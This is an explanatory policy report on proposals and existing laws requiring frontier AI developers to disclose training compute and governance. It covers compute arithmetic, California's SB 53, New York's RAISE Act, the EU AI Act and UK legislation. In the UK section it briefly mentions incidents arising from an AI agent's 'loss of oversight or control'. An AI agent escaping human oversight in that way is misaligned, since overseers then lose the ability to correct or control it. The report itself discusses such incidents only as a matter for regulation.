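# Mandatory public disclosure of training compute and governance by frontier AI developers

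## What the disclosure duty is and what it is for

Mandatory disclosure of training compute and governance is a proposed legal duty on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Each company would have to publish a disclosure statement once a year, after its board of directors approved the text. The statement would report how much computing power the company used to train its models, which training runs it carried out, and how it decides whether a model is too risky to develop further or release. The part on risk decisions, called the governance account, would cover who makes them, by what procedure, and what they decided.

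A FLOP, the unit of computing power in this report, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. Training a model means passing data through it while software adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, and every adjustment requires operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, under a rule that specifies which operations count. A training run is a single process of training a model, whether continuous or paused and resumed, with a start, an end and a compute total.

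A disclosure law needs a compute threshold to exempt small companies. The usual American figure is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), used this figure. Only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model above the legal threshold, would have to publish a statement.

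The total for a run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format. It calculates that at 40 percent utilisation they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months.

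### Why compute, and where it misleads

Compute appeals to regulators partly because they can count it. A company must also budget for it before training starts, so an expected figure exists months before anybody can test the model. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Research on "scaling laws", which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites as the scientific basis for compute thresholds, has found that performance improves predictably with more computation and data. Belfield (2025) adds in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another, so a government that has all four figures can compare them and ask about discrepancies.

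Very large training sites are also hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. That advantage may shrink, because newer methods of distributed training could let a developer spread a frontier-scale run over many smaller sites.

For single models, though, compute and capability are only loosely linked. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI's inputs and progress, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, but that assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

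Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can also make the model much more capable. For that reason, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), urged the administration to select developers for review rather than individual models. A disclosure duty on the company fits that advice. Regulators can use a compute total to decide which developers to question, but it is weak evidence of what a given model can do, which is a good reason to require developers to describe their governance as well.

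### What outsiders know now

AI labs disclose less about their training compute than they did in 2022. They used to give compute figures when they released large models, but OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety, according to Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. By December 2025, only IBM and Writer, of the 14 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), disclosed the compute of their final training run. Nine named their compute provider. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute were the most opaque.

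Outside estimates fill part of the gap. Epoch AI publishes a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a confidence label for each figure:

| Model (developer) | Estimate, FLOP | What the estimate rests on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameter count and dataset size | High-precision |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Training hardware and duration | Low-precision |
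| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, available hardware, company statements | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Reasoning from earlier Claude models | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Likely base model and Google's resources | Speculative |

When a developer gives too little information, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. On models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters near a legal threshold. Epoch's plausible range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider cannot tell whether it crossed 10²⁶.

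Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is higher than any figure in the table. It also estimates that the training used 246 million H100 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) and cost $490 million, but warns that the xAI statements behind these numbers are "often vague". In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although by its own count the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the summer of 2026. Either the growth slowed or a developer passed Grok 4 without publishing the number, and there isn't enough public information to tell which.

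No developer appears to have published a training-compute figure for a closed frontier model of 2026. The available figures are guesses. The LessWrong calculation above tries to size Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud, for which it gives about 10²⁷ FLOP. A second forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5. Neither post cites a figure from the developers.

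Whole-company capacity is a little better known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names OpenAI as the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI reported it in units of electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even an exact capacity figure would give little information about training runs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

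### What disclosure is for

People want this information for at least four reasons, and a statement that serves one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

Public accountability requires a company to publish both what it commits to do and what it then does. Belfield gives the example of testing. Before training, a company names the internal and external teams that will evaluate the model and says how many weeks they will get, so that after release anyone can check whether it kept to the plan. Disclosing that a model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train does little for accountability unless the governance account also records what the company had committed to do at that scale.

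Governments want early warning, which depends mostly on when developers report. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed "training run reports" to the UK government, ideally at least one month before training and again one month before deployment, covering the compute, the chips and their location. An annual statement cannot give early warning because it covers past activity, and a three-month run can begin and end between two statements. Early warning also does not require publication. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of current and upcoming training runs only to government actors, and evidence of risks and safeguards to other developers and independent experts as well. Anyone who wants the duty to provide warning therefore has to add a confidential filing, which a regulator receives but does not publish.

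Companies can be compared only if they all count the same things over the same period. As the GPT-5 case shows, one company could truthfully report only a small final run while a rival reported all the compute it used in development, and the rival would appear to have used more compute. Financial accounting solved a similar problem slowly. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how American accountants standardised existing business practice after the crash of 1929, and how the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then made regular reporting compulsory. O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project set out to do the same for AI, but he concedes that it "didn't get very far initially" because there was no standard language. Supporters of disclosure hope that comparison will push companies into a "race to the top", as a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation put it in Bloomberg Government's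 *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, but that depends on somebody reading the statements and acting on them.

Disclosure can also impose discipline inside the company, and this depends less on outside readers. If directors must sign a statement, they have reason to ask how the company reached its figures and who made the decisions. A named signatory, a written record and a penalty for false statements all help. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Mulani and Whittlestone, however, worry that reporting would discourage labs from running evaluations that might reveal risks, since labs could avoid embarrassing results by not running the tests. Requiring companies to list the tests they skipped, with reasons, in their governance accounts might reduce that temptation.

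### The main proposals

No enacted law requires an annual, public, board-approved statement that covers compute, runs and governance together. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several proposals contain parts of the full statement.

Belfield gives the fullest list of what to disclose about compute and training runs. Before a frontier run begins, a company would share the expected start and end dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data, the expected capability and risk level, and the location and ownership of the computing cluster. He argues that the burden is small because the company already has this information. That seems right about the cost. The harder objection, which Belfield grants, is that dates and compute can reveal a company's release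 plans and cost structure to competitors. He leaves open, case by case, what should go to the public and what should go only to trusted bodies such as the home government.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in the U.S. House, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure rules that include "the computational power used to train and operate" a model. The bill would cover companies that exceed 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, as well as companies that meet other criteria. The Commission would decide which information becomes public and which it keeps, and the bill does not require board approval. A House committee received it on 26 March 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026).

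A more radical proposal, circulated on AI forums, would have each lab publish audited totals of its compute, for training and for serving users, roughly every day. Rivals would watch one another's figures and warn of any sudden jump. A lab could still hide a secret training effort by recording its compute under another product, and the proposal's defenders rely on criminal penalties for executives to prevent this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a milder form of frequent reporting. Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and would report material changes within four business days.

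*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, focuses on governance. Large developers would publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of its tests. The accompanying *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* adds a responsible corporate officer, public self-certification of compliance, civil penalties for material violations and 30 days to correct a violation. The main safeguard is a ban on false statements about compliance, which would give employees who report a lie a clear violation of law to cite. Compute, along with measures such as revenue and research spending, helps determine which companies the proposal covers, but a company could comply fully without publishing how much compute it used.

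Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a private American company must begin public reporting once it has enough shareholders. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini proposes adding triggers such as valuation or revenue, so that the largest AI companies would publish audited accounts, material contracts and governance details without having to list on a stock exchange. Moini says explicitly that this is not a safety regime. The proposal is useful here because auditors and established forms already exist, but training compute would appear only as a cost, if at all.

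The most recent support is for board involvement. In September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which an independent board committee at each company oversees reports from internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*).

### Compliance in form and in substance

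Suppose a legislature put these parts together and passed the duty. A company could then comply in form, which means that the required document exists and covers the required headings. Or it could comply in substance, which means that the document is true, complete and specific enough for a reader to test or act on. Here is an invented sentence of the first kind:

> The company uses significant computing resources responsibly and maintains robust governance processes, with appropriate board oversight, to manage the risks of its models.

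This is boilerplate, wording that would fit any company and commits it to nothing. An equally invented sentence of the second kind might read:

> Between 3 February and 9 May the company trained one model above the threshold, using 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On 20 May the risk committee delayed its release by six weeks because the outside evaluator had not finished testing.

A reader can check parts of that sentence. The run lasted 95 days, so at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 percent utilisation it needed a little over 210,000 H100s, and the reader can ask whether the company had that many. The evaluator can confirm or deny the delay. But a precise sentence can still be false or incomplete. The company may have left out a second run or interpreted the counting rule generously, and the sentence would look the same.

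## What existing laws make developers disclose

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires frontier AI developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model. The EU requires them to keep the figure on file and give it to the regulator on request. California and New York use training compute to decide which companies their laws cover, but don't require those companies to report it. The UK has no frontier AI statute. Existing laws do require developers to disclose a fair amount about how they manage risk, and some of this would also belong in a governance disclosure.

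### California

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The Act defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

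The main public document is the "frontier AI framework". A large developer must post one on its website and describe how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it uses internal governance to make sure staff follow the procedures. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

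*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at AI labs, explains that a developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding. But the Act lists only the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the content to the company, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only include roughly what a product page would, namely the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, a website and a way to get in touch. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

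The Act requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to third parties, so a model used only internally never needs one. For internal use, a large developer sends summaries of any risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. California exempts these summaries from public records requests. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised totals.

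The Act uses training compute only to define which developers it covers. It does not require any developer to file or publish a compute figure, or to register as having crossed the threshold. Publishing a framework is only weak evidence that a company is above 10²⁶, because the large developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily before the law required it.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of the Act. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, partly to arrive at a test of coverage that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can hardly verify whether a model crosses a compute threshold while developers keep their compute secret, as the case of Claude Opus 4 shows.

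SB 53 does not require board approval either. A developer must describe its "internal governance practices", and it could satisfy that by describing a staff committee that has no contact with the board. The Act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. If a legislature added a compute figure to SB 53 without changing the redaction rule, some developers would presumably redact it as a trade secret.

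### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It began as a different kind of law but ended up close to California's. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that she signed separately on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version had two tests for a model, more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The final version follows California on which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

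The law firm Davis Polk describes the same two-tier structure, with the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, who must publish a framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen find the two laws similar, except that New York requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days.

New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. This has little in common with what supporters of mandatory compute disclosure want. Large developers also share the cost of administering the scheme.

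New York's registration requirement is useful because it would give the state a list of the companies that accept that they are large frontier developers. SB 53 does not give California such a list. But as in California, the compute threshold appears to determine only who must comply. A company with one model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a company with five models at ten times that level would file the same kind of form. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, notable mainly for its audit provisions.

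### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for individual models, and its compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although the developer can argue otherwise. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B each exceed the European threshold but fall below California's.

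The Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know before training ends that a run will cross 10²⁵, so the Commission can learn about a model while it is still in training. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The public can infer from the list that a model probably passed the threshold, but not by how much.

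Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must keep the documentation current and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities, but the public has no right to see it. The Act is the only law now in force that requires developers to record total training compute in a document a regulator can demand.

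The public gets a summary of the training data, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish using a template from the AI Office. The summary covers the kinds of sources and the main datasets, but it gives the size of the data only in bands too broad for anyone to estimate the training compute from them.

A Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission in other ways that it complies. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office may send more requests for information to companies that haven't signed, because it will understand less about how they work. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

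The Code covers some of the same risks as SB 53, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a framework for managing these risks and, for each model, a report on how they applied it. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

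The Code also comes closest to involving the board. It expects companies to assign oversight of systemic risk at a high level, for instance to a board risk or audit committee or a suitable independent body. This makes someone responsible for overseeing the process, but the Code does not require directors to approve a published document and answer for its contents.

### The American federal rule that never arrived

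For just under fifteen months, the United States had the beginnings of a federal reporting system that focused more on training runs than any of the laws above do.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Department of Commerce to make companies report their current and planned training of powerful models, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Companies with very large computing clusters would have to report each cluster's location and computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government survey industries important to national defence.

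The order set the reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of exactly the threshold size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The government could therefore use cluster reports to identify companies capable of such a run and ask how they were using the machines.

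On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out these instructions through quarterly reports. A company would report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster above the size threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It would have kept the answers confidential, as is normal for an industrial survey.

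President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never adopted the rule. He could end the reporting system with a signature because it rested on an executive order. Repealing a statutory duty would at least require a vote in Congress.

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to disclose their training compute or governance. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (October 2026), an interview with American lawyers, reports that the US has no comprehensive federal AI law and that state legislatures have more than 1,800 AI-related bills. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, emphasises collaboration with the private sector. Representative Beyer's bill, which includes a clause on computational power, has not become law.

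Federal legislation could also reduce what developers have to disclose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has been circulating a draft in Congress under which developers would test their models, be transparent about the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The public could gain or lose, depending on what the federal text required companies to publish. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

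### The United Kingdom

Britain's well-regarded AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

The UK government has come closest to legislating with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their technology suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment dates from 19 October 2026 and is meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

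Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. On her reading, a developer could become a "critical supplier" because a British energy company or data centre used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own).

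Miller works for HelmGuard, a company with a commercial interest in stricter monitoring, and he complains that the clause is too weak. But he wrote after MPs had debated it and quotes the condition that triggers the power, so his account is probably the better guide to what the clause does. Even the minister seemed unsure of its scope. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked him for an example of an incident the clause would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

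Smith and Miller agree that the clause is about the government obtaining information, which is very different from requiring companies to publish it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the wider package of pledges ministers announced in October contained "no obligation on AI developers". The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as in progress.

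MPs have asked for much more. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether its own models meet them.

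The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with legal power to require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and block deployment. None of the ten gaps is specifically about compute reporting or board approval, although a regulator that could pause a training run would need a way to know the run was happening.

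The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has moved partway towards the committee's position. On 30 November he told MPs that developers should be transparent about risks and report incidents, and that independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to secure these principles in an international "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Such an agreement would not by itself require companies to publish anything.

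Critics of regulation worry that developers will keep their models out of Britain, which is a fair concern for a country with no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK, compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the AI Act probably explains only part of the EU's 11 percent. The figures also provide little evidence about what a disclosure duty alone would do.

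### Which parts would be new

The table lists what each regime requires. It includes the abandoned Commerce rule because no rule in force covers training runs in the same way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Proposed US Commerce rule, 2024 (never adopted) | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Two tiers, with California's test for models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market | Companies with runs above 10²⁶ FLOP or very large clusters | Nobody |
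| **To the public** | Risk framework; report on each released model | Risk framework | Training-data summary; summaries of risk documents where necessary | Nothing | Nothing |
| **To the authorities** | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | Identity and ownership; incidents | Notification; technical documentation on request; risk reports; incidents | Current and planned runs; clusters; answers to questions | Nothing by statute |
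| **How often** | Yearly review; at each release; quarterly summaries | Filing before a model is developed or used in the state; incidents in 72 hours | Notification within two weeks; documentation kept current | Quarterly | – |
| **Training compute** | Threshold only | Threshold only | Yes, to regulators on request | Threshold; regulator could ask for more | No |
| **List of training runs** | No | No | No | Yes, to the regulator | No |
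| **Board approval** | No | No | No, but high-level oversight of risk | No | No |

A requirement to publish training compute would be new in California and New York, where even regulators have no right to receive the figure routinely. The change would be smaller in the EU, where developers already have to calculate and record their training compute and would only need to publish it. This supports Belfield's point that the burden would be small, at least for companies that sell their models in Europe.

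The European figure leaves out some models, however, because the Act's duties apply only to companies that put models on the EU market. Suppose a company completes the invented 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run from the previous section and then decides to use the model only internally. The Californian public would learn nothing about it, although the Office of Emergency Services might receive a summary of the risks. The AI Office would probably have no right to the documentation if the model never reached the European market. Under the Commerce rule, the US government would have learned of the run before it began. A public list of training runs, the part of the proposal with the least precedent in current law, would reveal it to everyone within about a year.

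Governance is the area with the most overlap. SB 53 frameworks already explain how a company intends to assess risk, and the transparency reports summarise what its assessments found. A governance account would add the company's decisions, including any to delay or abandon a model, and would cover a whole year. Apart from the yearly review of frameworks, the existing public duties depend on events, mainly model releases, so a company that released nothing for a year would have almost nothing new to publish, however much it trained.

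None of the regimes in the table requires a developer's board to approve a published statement. The EU's Code does mention a committee that could approve one, and the White House accord of September 2026 contains a similar commitment, but it is not legally binding.

No British statute currently defines a frontier developer or requires one to make any claims about its training runs or safety decisions. The committee's proposed bill is the obvious place to add a disclosure duty. The duty would need a regulator with the power to verify safety claims, and that regulator could only verify claims that companies had made.

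## Counting the training compute and deciding who must report

A regulator can check a compute figure only if the law specifies how companies should calculate it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that compute has no accounting standard and that some large companies lack consistent records across divisions. When a company's total is near the reporting threshold, one disputed item can decide whether it has to report.

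### Two ways to calculate a total

One method starts from the model's design. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the forward pass the model processes a token, and each parameter (a learned number in the model) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

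training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 400 billion for each token, the number to enter in the formula is 400 billion.

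The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the others, whose number grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1-405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

The other method is the hardware formula from the first section: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method for counting compute towards the AI Act's threshold.

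Take an invented company that trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. It uses 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, at 40 percent utilisation for 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. The two calculations are:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

25,000 × (7.2 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it based on how well it does. Some of the training text was synthetic data, which the company had generated with another model. The figures below are invented.

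| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text (pretraining) | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 × 10²⁶ |

If the duty begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, this company has to report only if the synthetic data counts. The Commission's rules would count it, provided the company kept the data private. California's definition covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Synthetic data isn't on that list, so the company would have a decent argument that it was exempt.

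The two methods agree exactly here only because the example is invented. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 real models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Much of the difficulty for outsiders comes from having to guess utilisation. It usually falls between 20 and 60 percent when companies train language models, so a guess could be wrong by a factor of three. The company can measure utilisation, but its tools need checking. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, in *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), found that profilers, programs that record what a chip is doing, sometimes overcount or undercount operations.

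Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both totals and that regulators compare an average of the two with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. The choice of mean can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If the two totals were 7.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.44 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean would be just above 10²⁶ and the harmonic mean just below it. It would be better to use one method for the legal threshold and the other as a check, with an explanation of any large gap. The hardware method seems the better choice for the threshold because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

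### Two sets of principles

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives the view of an industry body that represents major AI developers. It recommends that companies:

- count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision;
- choose a calculation method to suit the context;
- leave out operations repeated to save memory;
- leave out discarded versions of a model;
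- treat several models as one only if they have had some training together;
- ignore approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent;
- report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, criticises several of these as loopholes and proposes seven principles. Under these, a developer should count everything a project uses, but may exempt free, open resources that came from others and work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, but must file an itemised report that an auditor can check. Legislators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

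The two documents conflict mainly because they measure different things. The Forum treats compute as a proxy for a model's capability, so it leaves out operations that didn't improve the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier worry about how companies will behave once a low total exempts them from regulation, so they count the developer's whole effort. Both sides also have a stake in the rules. The Forum's members would have to comply with them, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter AI regulation and funds fellowships for Casper and Bailey.

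| What to count | Frontier Model Forum | Casper, Bailey and Schreier | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations repeated to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave out | Count | Leave out if only people learned from them |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Count | Count unless the data are public |
| Training a "teacher" model | No specific rule | Count | Leave out |
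| Low-precision operations | Count equally | No specific rule | Count equally |
| Models built from other models | Count all if trained together | Count, except free open models from others | Count all |
| Safety work | No specific rule | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Leave out testing |
| Room for error | 5 percent for approximations | Reasonable estimates | 30 percent overall |

### The choices a counting rule must settle

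**Repeated operations.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. If a company repeats the whole forward pass once, training takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. In the invented example, pretraining would rise from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding just the reinforcement learning would then take the company's total past 10²⁶.

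The hardware formula can include or exclude repeated operations, depending on what "utilisation" means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which counts each operation once, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts the repeats. The Forum and the Commission are probably right to leave repeats out of the headline total, since two companies that train identical models should report the same figure even if one has less memory. But companies should still disclose the repeats separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, a difference that would look like a hidden run if the company didn't explain it.

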